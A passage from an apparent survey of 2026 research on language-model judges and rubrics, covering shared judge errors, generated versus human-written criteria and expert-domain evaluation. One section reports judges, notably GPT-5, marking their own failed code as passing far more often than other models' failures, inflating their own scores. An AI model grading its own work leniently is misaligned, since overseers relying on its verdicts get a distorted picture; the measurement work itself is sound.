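Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that different judges shared errors much more often. They compared three inexpensive language-model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. Most of the criteria required a rating on a scale, for example of an essay's grammar. On the 84 ratings where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent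 of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%.

Some of these apparent errors may be the fault of the labels. Among items that several people had rated, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the criteria didn't state, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top mark. If so, adding judges wouldn't help, because they would all read the same incomplete criterion and make the same mistake. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, the median verdict of several judges never clearly beat the most accurate single judge.

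A cheaper alternative is to ask one judge several times and take the majority vote. This raised scores by up to about four points in Peng and colleagues' coding tests, with most of the gain coming in the first three to five votes. Voting corrects random errors but reinforces consistent ones. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria. A single vote was correct on 10.5% of those, and the majority of nine votes was never correct.

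### Self-preference

A judge may also be too generous to its own outputs or those of its model family. This bias is hard to measure when the only evidence of quality is another model's judgment, so Pombal and colleagues began with criteria that a program can check. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. For LiveCodeBench, each of 5,685 hidden tests served as a criterion, and the judge predicted whether a program would pass it. Twelve models both wrote the responses and judged them.

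Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of criteria failed by model $G$'s responses that judge $J$ wrongly marks as met. The self-preference ratio is

$$R(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S_J|}\sum_{G \in S_J} O(J,G)}$$

where $S_J$ is the set of models from other families. The numerator is how often the judge excuses its own failures, and the denominator is how often it excuses those of unrelated models. A judge that is equally lenient to everyone has a ratio of 1. A second version of the ratio puts the judge's relatives in the numerator, to measure favoritism toward the family.

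On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were only slightly above, and Pombal and colleagues count two as statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on only 32 failed criteria, seven of which it wrongly marked as met, and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53. The LiveCodeBench results were much clearer, with eight judges significantly above 1. The table shows six of the 12 judges.

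| Judge | Own failures marked as met | Other families' failures marked as met | Ratio | Accuracy on all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 79% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 65% |

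GPT-5 is the most accurate judge, but it also has by far the highest ratio of the rate at which it excuses its own failures to the rate at which it excuses other models' failures. The ratio is high mainly because GPT-5 rarely excuses other models' failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 excuses its own failures just as often, but it also excuses 22% of other models' failures, so its ratio is only 1.7.

The problem barely affects the accuracy figure because GPT-5's programs rarely fail. They failed 337 of the 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 as a judge wrongly passed 128 of those failures. These mistakes make up about 0.2% of the roughly 68,000 verdicts across all 12 models. If GPT-5 had wrongly passed its own failures at the 1.9% rate it applied to others, it would have made about six such mistakes, and its overall accuracy would hardly have changed. But all 128 mistakes favor GPT-5, and they raise its own pass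 rate by more than two percentage points.

Difficulty explains part of the effect, since a strong model's failures may be subtle enough to fool any judge, but it does not explain all of it. When Pombal and colleagues compared only responses of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 and 14.7 in the two hardest groups that they highlight, 7.4 in an easier one and zero in the easiest. When they compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed, the ratio ranged from 5.5 to 12.3.

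These controls can't show that GPT-5 favors its programs because they are its own. A model that misunderstands how a piece of code behaves when writing it may make the same mistake when grading it, even without recognizing the code. The nine open-weight judges, which were asked to identify their own outputs, provide some evidence that recognition plays a role. On LiveCodeBench, their combined ratio was 1.88 for programs they recognized and 0.72 for those they did not. But a model might more easily recognize programs that follow its usual habits, including its usual mistakes. Either way, a developer gets a judge that overlooks the failures of the model it came from.

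Pombal and colleagues then tested the judges on HealthBench, where the physicians' criteria require judgment and no program can supply the right answer, so they used the majority verdict of five judges from different families as the reference. Self-preference was not universal. Six of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1, led by GPT-5 at 1.54, while four were significantly below 1, including both Llama models. These ratios probably understate self-preference, because the reference includes a judge from each model's own family. Without that family's vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

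After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own responses 4.6 points too high relative to the reference on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. Differences of that size could easily change a ranking. Self-preference was stronger on negative criteria and on some topics, including emergency referrals and communication. For communication, a judge's odds of being too generous rose by an extra factor of 6.5 when the response was its own, though the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 38.

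On IFEval, self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two responses than when they checked criteria, perhaps because a judge recognizes its own response more easily beside another. Checking one criterion per call produced slightly more self-preference than checking all of them together. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 at high reasoning effort, even though its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

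Using several judges helps more but doesn't fully solve the problem. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, so much of the remaining 4.2 probably reflects failures that are hard for any judge to spot. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant. A vote can't remove errors that most judges share, and Pombal and colleagues found that their judges agreed more than chance would predict even on criteria that every response had failed.

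### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

So far, we have assumed that the judge's verdict depends on the response. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption by training a small classifier to predict the verdict from the text of the criterion, without the response or the conversation. The criteria came from HealthBench, four models wrote the responses, and the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The classifier's balanced accuracy ranged from 80% to 88%, depending on which model wrote the responses.

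A classifier can predict even a perfect judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most answers to a health question will advise seeing a doctor, but few will give the exact dose of a second-line drug. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that the judge ignored the responses.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two reversal tests. In one, they had another small model, Mistral-7B, write two responses for the same conversation and criterion, one that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge got both right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44.4%, and got both wrong in 17.8%. Flipping a coin for each verdict would get both right in 25% of pairs. About 60% of the judge's individual verdicts were correct, so its verdicts depended on the responses, but only weakly.

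The other test kept the response the same and used Mistral-7B to reverse the criterion's meaning. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% from another. In nearly all other cases, the verdict was "not met" for both versions of the criterion.

That looks worse than the first result but is harder to interpret, because a response can fail both a criterion and its opposite. If a response never mentions the fridge, it meets neither "Says to refrigerate the rice" nor "Says to leave the rice out of the fridge". Only a strict negation, such as "Does not say to refrigerate the rice", guarantees that the correct verdict changes. Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversed criteria by hand, but a criterion can reverse the original's meaning without strictly negating it.

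The first reversal test is good evidence that this judge often fails to track the content of a response, unless many of Mistral-7B's responses were faulty. The test reveals little about current frontier judges, which respond to the evidence well enough to reach about 90% balanced accuracy on much longer texts. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts could show how much of its success comes from the judge's tendencies. If it predicted those verdicts equally well, it would mostly be measuring how hard each criterion is to meet.

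## Whether generated criteria bring judges closer to experts

To find out whether a generated rubric helps, researchers need to test the same judge with no rubric, with the generated one and with a human-written one. The no-rubric test shows whether the generated rubric helps or harms, and the human-written rubric shows how much better the judge could have done. Few studies run all three tests. The verdicts used as a reference also often come from paid annotators or website visitors, who may know little about the subject of the responses.

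### The RubricBench comparison

Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench to compare all three conditions. They began with existing collections of response pairs, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2, in which a label marks the better response. From these they kept 1,147 pairs that a careless judge would probably get wrong. A pair could qualify in three ways:

- The prompt makes several demands, some of them unstated. A user who wants blockchain explained to their grandparents, for example, doesn't want jargon.
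- The worse response looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone.
- Models reason badly about the pair. Zhang and colleagues had several judge models write out their evaluations and looked for at least two kinds of fallacy, such as an invented step or a forgotten instruction.

About 37% of the pairs are general chat, and coding and science make up 24% each. The rest test instruction following and safety.

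Nine annotators, practitioners and PhD students in computer science or related fields, wrote the rubrics. They saw the prompt but neither response, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the answer they liked. For each prompt, two annotators independently drafted a rubric. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts, keeping only criteria with consensus and cutting anything subjective or inessential. The team also checked the rubrics for contradictions and overlap, and tried some on other model responses. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria.

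The table shows each judge's preference accuracy, in percent. In the middle column, the judge wrote its own rubric from the prompt.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
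| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Each of the seven judges did better with its own rubric than with none, but most improved only slightly. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points and GPT-4o-mini gained 6.5, and both had started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The five judges that started above 50% gained between 1.6 and 4.4 points. With 1,147 pairs, a gain of two or three points for one judge could easily be due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain gains for all seven.

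Without a list of criteria, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 11 points below chance. A judge scores that far below chance only if something keeps pushing it toward the wrong answer, and the filtering selected for pairs that do this. Among the pairs that qualified by length, the shorter response was always the correct choice. Some of DeepSeek-v3.2's gain may therefore come from having a list to work through, whatever it contained, instead of judging by length and polish.

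The human-written rubrics beat the judges' own by 22 to 28 points. The choice of generation method makes much less difference. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge, TICK reached 50.4%, CheckEval 53.8% and OpenRubric 57.8%. (OpenRubric's prompt sorts criteria into hard constraints, core requirements, optional points of style and pitfalls.)

Using more compute to generate the rubrics didn't help either. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed around 57%. Having the model revise its rubric repeatedly changed accuracy by about a point at most. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from each human-written rubric, and 85.3% with up to eight. So a lack of criteria does not explain the generated rubrics' poor results on these pairs.

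### Judges that do as well without a rubric

Later in 2026, *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues) reran RubricBench with newer judges. Each judge wrote four to seven criteria from the prompt, then compared the two responses against them.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 57.6 | −6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | −0.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 57.9 | 60.1 | +2.2 |
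| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 | +7.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 | −4.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 | +3.8 |

With a rubric, three judges gained and four lost. Across five of them, excluding GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, the average was 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with one.

Three of these judges also appear in the earlier study. The gains for GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini-3-Flash are about the same in both, and so is the advantage of human-written rubrics, which took GPT-OSS-120B to 83.1%. But GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2% without a rubric in the first study and 56.1% in the second, on the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe their no-rubric judges as giving a verdict without intermediate reasoning, which might explain some of the difference, but both papers print nearly the same no-rubric prompt, and it asks for reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's own rubric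 appears to raise its score by 6.5 points in one study and lower it by 4.3 in the other, mostly because the baseline changed, so a large gain over a poor baseline deserves some suspicion.

On benchmarks without RubricBench's filtering, self-written rubrics clearly lowered accuracy. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and its average accuracy was 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own. Accuracy fell in ten of the benchmarks' 12 categories, including RewardBench's ordinary chat category, where it dropped from 96.1% to 80.7%.

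The judging prompt may explain this, because it told the judge to use only the rubric's criteria. A judge that follows this instruction has to ignore any mistake the rubric doesn't cover, as in the rice example. The unaided judge is already right 96% of the time, so the restriction can overturn many more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also found large losses. It used two benchmarks. JudgeBench tests knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, and its labels mark which response is correct. The paper used the 350 JudgeBench pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both responses. Its PPE set has about 10,200 pairs labeled with votes from Chatbot Arena, so it measures what visitors to that site prefer. The judge wrote its rubric either from the prompt alone or from the prompt and eight sample responses,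 four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Rubric | GPT-4o on JudgeBench | GPT-4o on PPE | Llama 3.1 405B on JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B on PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| From the prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |

Prompt-only rubrics lowered both judges' scores by at least ten points on both benchmarks. On JudgeBench, accuracy fell below 50%, which is strange if the criteria are merely vague. Ties may be responsible. The judge checks each response separately here, and a response wins only if its total is strictly higher. Two answers by the same model to the same question could easily meet all the same generic criteria. If a tie counts as an error, a rubric that can't separate the responses will look worse than guessing.

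Sample responses reversed most of the losses, but only GPT-4o on JudgeBench did better than with no rubric. On PPE, GPT-4o's remaining loss of 2.4 points is probably real given the number of pairs, while Llama's loss of one point may be noise. Shen and colleagues' more elaborate method of refining rubrics beat the no-rubric judge in all four comparisons, so the losses aren't inherent in generated criteria.

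### Using a checklist only when the judge is unsure

If a checklist can help on hard pairs and hurt on easy ones, a developer might use it only where the judge's verdicts are inconsistent. Furuhashi and colleagues tested this idea with eight judges, from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, using checklists that GPT-4o wrote in the six ways described earlier.

Each judge first compared the responses in a pair ten times without a checklist, five times in each order. If the number of dissenting votes reached a set threshold, such as three in a seven-to-three split, the judge repeated the comparison with a checklist. The 885 pairs came from LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following that includes pairs designed to mislead model judges. In the rating task, which used 250 responses from another benchmark, InFoBench, the judge used a checklist if its ten ratings of a response varied enough.

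On the pairs, selective use produced a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. Chance alone would produce only a couple. The improvements depended much more on the judge than on the method:

| Judge | Methods with a significant improvement, out of six |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 |
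| Mistral Small 24B | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the smaller Gemma model improved with every method and the larger one improved with none. These judges are also old as of late 2026, so a threshold that suits GPT-4o may not suit a current model.

Checklists were of some use to judges despite the result of zero out of six. Six of the eight judges, including the four in the bottom rows, were least accurate on the pairs when they had no checklist. The gains for small models were slight, though. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that judges may already consider most of what a checklist contains.

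When judges rated single responses, using generated criteria selectively never significantly improved their agreement with human ratings, whatever the judge or method. Disagreement among the annotators may partly explain this. Three people rated each response, and their ratings correlated at only 0.35 on the easier prompts and 0.52 on the harder ones, so a judge can't agree closely with their average. Also, 250 responses are too few to detect a small gain.

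### Why the studies disagree

The judge's accuracy without a rubric explains some of the differences. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained most in the first RubricBench study, where it started at 38.8%, and Qwen3.5-397B lost most in the second, where it started highest. But starting accuracy doesn't predict the effect well for judges in the middle. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash started within half a point of each other in Sun and colleagues' run, yet using their own rubrics made one more accurate and the other less. Each judge also wrote its own criteria, so a bad result could come from poor criteria or from poor use of them.

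The effect of generated criteria also depends on the task. When a prompt contains explicit requirements, a model can copy most of the useful criteria from it. Precise instruction following was one of the two categories in which GPT-OSS-120B improved on the unfiltered benchmarks, from 67.5% to 70.2%. On RubricBench, GPT-5.4's own rubrics raised its accuracy on instruction following from 66.1% to 71.0% but lowered it on science from 69.6% to 65.6% and on code from 64.9% to 60.1%. The instruction-following figures are uncertain because they cover only about a hundred pairs, but the direction makes sense, because the hard part of a science question is knowing the answer, and a criterion like "Is the final answer correct?" doesn't supply it. LLMBar consists of instruction-following pairs, which probably helped the checklists in Furuhashi and colleagues' study.

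RubricBench selects hard pairs, which lowers the baseline accuracy. Without a rubric, GPT-OSS-120B averages about 80% on RewardBench 2, one of the collections RubricBench draws from, and 55% on RubricBench. At 55%, almost any change of procedure has room to improve accuracy, and a mediocre rubric that would lower accuracy on ordinary pairs may look useful on hard ones.

Sample responses can also give the rubric writer information that the prompt lacks. For a math problem, eight attempted solutions may reveal the right answer or at least show where the attempts diverge. Half of the samples in Shen and colleagues' study came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's jump to 66.8% on JudgeBench could partly be due to Gemini's answers. But Llama 3.1 405B had samples from the same two models and still fell slightly short of its no-rubric score, so access to the samples was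 not enough to improve its judging. On PPE, where votes depend on taste as well as correctness, the samples contained less information that could settle a comparison.

### Whether the criteria are the bottleneck

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can apply good criteria but are weak at writing them. To separate the two skills, they had two people judge 100 RubricBench pairs with each kind of rubric, and had Gemini do the same.

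| | Human-written rubric | Rubric by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini as judge | 83% | 54% |

Replacing the model with a person added 7 to 9 points, and replacing the rubric added about 30, so the choice of criteria clearly mattered more on these pairs than who applied them. But the people never judged the pairs without a rubric, so these results don't show whether Gemini's criteria misled them (if they would have reached 85% unaided) or were merely useless (if they would have reached 61%).

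The gap may also be narrower elsewhere, partly because of how the pairs were filtered. Zhang and colleagues kept some pairs because models reasoned badly about them, and a model that misunderstands what a prompt requires is likely to write a rubric with the same misunderstanding. The filtering therefore lowers accuracy when the judge has no rubric or writes its own, but it doesn't affect human-written criteria. On the unfiltered benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B is right 87% of the time with no rubric, so even perfect criteria could add only 13 points. Nobody has tested human-written rubrics on those benchmarks in the same way, so the size of the gap on ordinary pairs is unknown.

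The human-written rubrics also had the benefit of editing. Each one combines two drafts, a reviewer's cuts and a final check, while the basic generated rubric is a single draft. People's first drafts can be poor too. In the clinical study by Shah and colleagues, clinicians picked the best and worst of several notes and then wrote a rubric. The rubric passed only if the scoring model rated the best note above the worst in every combination of three runs. Of the 5,797 rubrics they created, 3,060 (53%) passed.

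Zhang and colleagues' experiments only partly answer this objection. They show that a model doesn't fix its rubrics by writing more of them or revising them, but not what would happen if an independent reviewer cut the weak criteria, or how a single annotator's unreviewed draft would compare with a model's. Two randomly chosen human criteria might work so well because the reviewer kept only those with consensus.

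The RubricBench pairs include human preferences from several sources, along with material from GPQA and MBPP, which test science and programming with questions that have checkable answers. Where the labels reflect preferences, the people who wrote the rubrics may share tastes with the people who supplied the labels, such as a liking for brevity or for clarifying questions. Their criteria would then predict the labels well even where reasonable people could disagree.

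Sun and colleagues had a model propose general criteria from preference pairs in HelpSteer3, then used the preference labels to choose and weight them. With these criteria, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% as a judge on RubricBench, almost the same as its 83.1% with human-written rubrics. Their main result supports the view that better criteria can close the gap without changing the judge. But HelpSteer3 is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the test set, which prevents copying but doesn't remove any labeling habits the two datasets share. The learned and human-written criteria also led to different verdicts on 27% of pairs, so the judge apparently matched the labels about equally often using rather different standards.

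The labels also contain some errors. Sun and colleagues examined the 42 pairs that the judge got wrong with both kinds of criteria. They attributed 18 of these to taste, 19 to requirements that the judge couldn't check reliably, and five to probable mistakes in the labels. Five is a minimum, because they looked for label errors only among these pairs.

Furuhashi and colleagues also found that a criterion can be reasonable even if it lowers a judge's agreement with people. Using Qwen2.5 7B as the judge, they took checklists that had moved its verdicts away from the human ones and removed one criterion at a time. About 40% of the criteria were harmful, meaning that agreement improved without them, usually by very little. The researchers read the 204 most harmful criteria and considered 87% of them reasonable, and most of the reasonable ones matched criteria in human-written checklists. One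 harmful criterion was whether a rewritten email kept a professional tone, which was the main purpose of the request. Either the small judge applied these criteria badly, or the annotators' overall ratings didn't follow the standards that people put in checklists.

### Agreement with domain experts

A judge that agrees with Chatbot Arena voters may still disagree with a doctor or lawyer, because voters may prefer a confident answer that a specialist would reject. RubricBench's annotators know how to evaluate language models, but writing a rubric for a medical or legal response may require medical or legal expertise. The 2026 studies with domain experts each cover only part of the three-way comparison.

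Shah and colleagues compared rubrics written by clinicians with rubrics written by o3, an OpenAI model. Each of their 823 cases had two rubrics by clinicians and one by o3. For each of seven versions of a note-writing tool, all three rubrics were used to rank the same ten notes per case. The table shows the median Kendall's tau between the rankings.

| Version of the tool | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and o3's |
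|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first four versions, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' clearly less than the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. For the last three, they agreed at least as well. Shah and colleagues attribute part of the change to what they call ceiling compression. Newer underlying models had improved the notes, raising the median score from 84% to about 95%, and notes that are nearly all good are harder to rank. They attribute the rest to o3's rubrics getting better, because agreement with those rubrics rose slightly instead of falling.

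That second explanation is doubtful. The model produced 823 rubrics, one per case, so the same rubrics seem to have been used for all seven versions, and only the notes changed. The clinicians wrote their criteria after comparing sample notes, whereas o3 saw only the transcript and the patient's records. If the clinicians' criteria targeted flaws that later versions no longer had, those criteria would no longer distinguish between the notes, and the ranking would depend more on general points. All three rubrics would share some of these points, because every rubric had to include criteria on completeness and on not repeating the chart. This is only a guess, but it would produce the same pattern without any change in the rubrics.

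The study also compares rubrics with each other. Two rubrics can rank notes similarly because both miss the same problem, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that similar rankings don't imply clinical equivalence. A more direct test would check whether o3's rubric scores the note a clinician chose as best above the one the clinician chose as worst, and whether a judge with no rubric can do the same.

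*JudgmentBench* offers some evidence from law that experts can judge worse with criteria fixed in advance than without any. Its annotators, practicing attorneys judging responses to 30 real-world legal tasks, did better with direct comparisons than with rubrics. The RubricBench results might suggest the opposite. However, *JudgmentBench* measured the attorneys' judgments against the level of quality the researchers intended each response to have, and a rubric might be better for finding a specific legal error than for sorting whole responses.

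Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a model can improve criteria that experts have already written. They used five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite more clearly the clauses of existing rubrics on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses. It saw no human verdicts while rewriting.

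On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by three experts, the rewriting made the judges more consistent with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, rose by 0.069. Rewriting the control clauses barely changed agreement, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. But the judges came no closer to the experts. Their Kendall's tau with the experts changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021, which is consistent with at most a small improvement.

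In the HealthBench data, physicians had decided whether each response met a given criterion. The rewriting didn't make the judges more consistent, and their agreement with the physicians fell by 0.023 on an F1 scale from 0 to 1, though that drop isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A simpler approach, having the model rewrite every criterion once without knowing where judges disagreed, made no detectable difference to agreement with the physicians. Changing the prompt around the criteria had a larger effect, with agreement falling by 0.062 when Han and Kim used HealthBench's official grading prompt instead of their own.

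## What generated criteria leave out

Preference accuracy doesn't show which criteria a generated rubric is missing. To find out, Zhang and colleagues compared generated rubrics for RubricBench's prompts with the human-written ones, criterion by criterion, for five generation methods. (Auto-Rubric in the table is a different system from the Autorubric software described earlier.)

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Rubric recall | Unmatched criteria |
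|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval, the best method by this measure, recovered only about half of the human-written criteria. Zhang and colleagues suggest it did best because it starts from broad dimensions that people chose.

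The model Qwen3-30B-A3B decided which criteria matched. It was told to count a generated criterion only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses as a human-written one. On the rice question, "Says to refrigerate the rice promptly" wouldn't match "Says to refrigerate the rice within two hours of cooking", because it is vaguer. A looser standard would give higher recall, as it did for RubricRAG. People who labeled 200 generated criteria by hand agreed with the model on 79%. If 70% of the sample matched nothing, always answering "no match" would have given 70% agreement, so the 79% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

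The unmatched share is harder to interpret. The human-written rubrics contain only a few essential criteria, so a sensible but minor generated criterion will match none of them. A generated rubric with all five human-written criteria and ten other reasonable ones would have 100% recall, but 67% of its criteria would be unmatched.

Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 732 generated criteria and 574 human-written ones from 1 to 5 on how necessary each was to what the user wanted, and on how strict it was about wording, format or content. The model gave the lowest necessity rating, meaning irrelevant or invented, to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones. It rated 13.7% of the generated criteria and 8.4% of the human-written ones as both strict and unnecessary. Strictness and necessity were also more strongly correlated in the human-written criteria (0.31)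 than in the generated ones (0.13).

These ratings suggest that most unmatched criteria are relevant, since the share rated irrelevant is far below the unmatched share for each of the five methods. But the ratings are probably rough. A tenth of the human-written criteria got the lowest score for necessity, even though a reviewer had already removed everything inessential. The rater may undervalue requirements that the user didn't state, which generated rubrics often lack.

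Recall is also a poor guide to how well a rubric works. OpenRubric recovers nearly half of the human-written criteria, or two to three for a typical prompt. Yet Gemini-3-Flash judged far more accurately with two human-written criteria drawn at random than with OpenRubric's full list. One likely reason is that generated rubrics recover the obvious criteria, which both responses in a pair often meet, while a random draw sometimes includes one that distinguishes the two responses. The dozen or so other criteria in the generated rubric may also outweigh the useful ones.

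### Requirements that only an expert would list

Professional work has requirements that RubricBench's annotators might not know. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 11 professional tasks, including legal case summaries, clinical notes and descriptions of molecules, with rubrics that domain experts designed or validated. The rubric for legal case summaries has 26 items and took more than ten hours of expert time to create. A summary for lawyers has to identify, among other things, the cause of action, its statutory or constitutional basis, and the remedy sought.

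Ruan and colleagues write that language models can't yet produce criteria of this quality, and that WildBench's generated checklists miss requirements that take expert knowledge to write. This judgment may not hold for current models, since it dates from 2025 and WildBench's checklists came from 2024 models.

The results also show that a rubric can cover the right topics and still miss most of the errors. The models' outputs addressed more than 67% of the rubric items, but when the judge compared the content of each item with an expert's reference, the best model's F1 score was only 26.8%. A criterion like "Identifies the cause of action" would pass many of those outputs because they name one, even though it is the wrong one. To fail them, the judge needs the correct answer, either in the criterion or from another source.

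### Two rubrics that reverse the verdict

In the clearest RubricBench examples, the missing requirement takes no specialist knowledge at all. One user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric has three criteria:

- The response identifies that key information is missing, such as the interest rate and how often interest compounds.
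- It avoids calculating a specific figure from guessed values.
- It asks the user for the missing information.

The generated rubric instead checked whether the arithmetic was right given the response's assumptions. One response only asked for the rate. It met all the human-written criteria but failed the generated rubric because it didn't produce a number. The other response assumed a rate of 3% and calculated the savings, so it passed the generated rubric but failed the human-written one.

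The guess greatly affects the result. If the user meant a single deposit with interest compounded yearly, 120,000 grows in 30 years to about 291,000 at 3% and about 689,000 at 6%. Both calculations are correct, so a criterion about arithmetic doesn't separate a useful figure from a misleading one. The human-written rubric is also debatable. The most helpful response might show the result for a few possible rates and then ask which one applies, and the second criterion could count against it.

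The other example, which also came up earlier as a case of judge error, is the request for Java code that converts every SQL query into a MongoDB query. The human-written rubric requires a response to acknowledge that handling every case is unrealistic, say which queries it supports and excludes, and implement the supported ones. The generated rubric requires particular libraries and design patterns that the user never mentioned. It also treats "all cases" as an achievable requirement.

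One response was a partial converter that claimed to handle everything. The other said that this was infeasible and offered a converter for a limited set of queries. The generated rubric favored the first and rejected the second for being incomplete. Neither response was complete, so the honest one lost because it admitted this. (Elsewhere in their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe a response to this prompt whose conversion logic consisted only of comments. If that is the same response, it was more honest than useful.)

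In both cases, the rubric writer took the user's premise for granted. The wrong response won in the savings case because the rubric not only lacked a criterion about the interest rate but also contained one that made sense only if the question could be answered. Without that second flaw, the two responses might have tied. Zhang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't report how common such reversals are.

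### When the right response is a refusal

Generated rubrics did especially badly on RubricBench's roughly 80 safety pairs. Across eight combinations of judge and generation method, judges picked the right response in 25% to 39% of these pairs. With human-written rubrics, they picked it in 89% to 95%.

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a detailed, fetishistic description of a real singer's headless body. The human-written rubric requires a brief and respectful refusal. The generated rubric has criteria for dialogue, sensory detail and the inclusion of every requested event, but none for refusing, so a judge that follows it has to reject the refusal.

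The judges usually preferred the wrong response on the safety pairs even without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini was right on 33% of the pairs and DeepSeek-v3.2 on 34%, about the same as with generated criteria.

The filtering probably made the results look worse than they would be on ordinary safety prompts. It favored pairs in which the worse response was much longer, which is typical when the better response is a short refusal. If most of the pairs are like this, the test also can't detect the opposite mistake of demanding refusals for harmless questions. A rubric writer that demanded a refusal for every prompt would do well on these pairs.

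### Planting errors in medical answers

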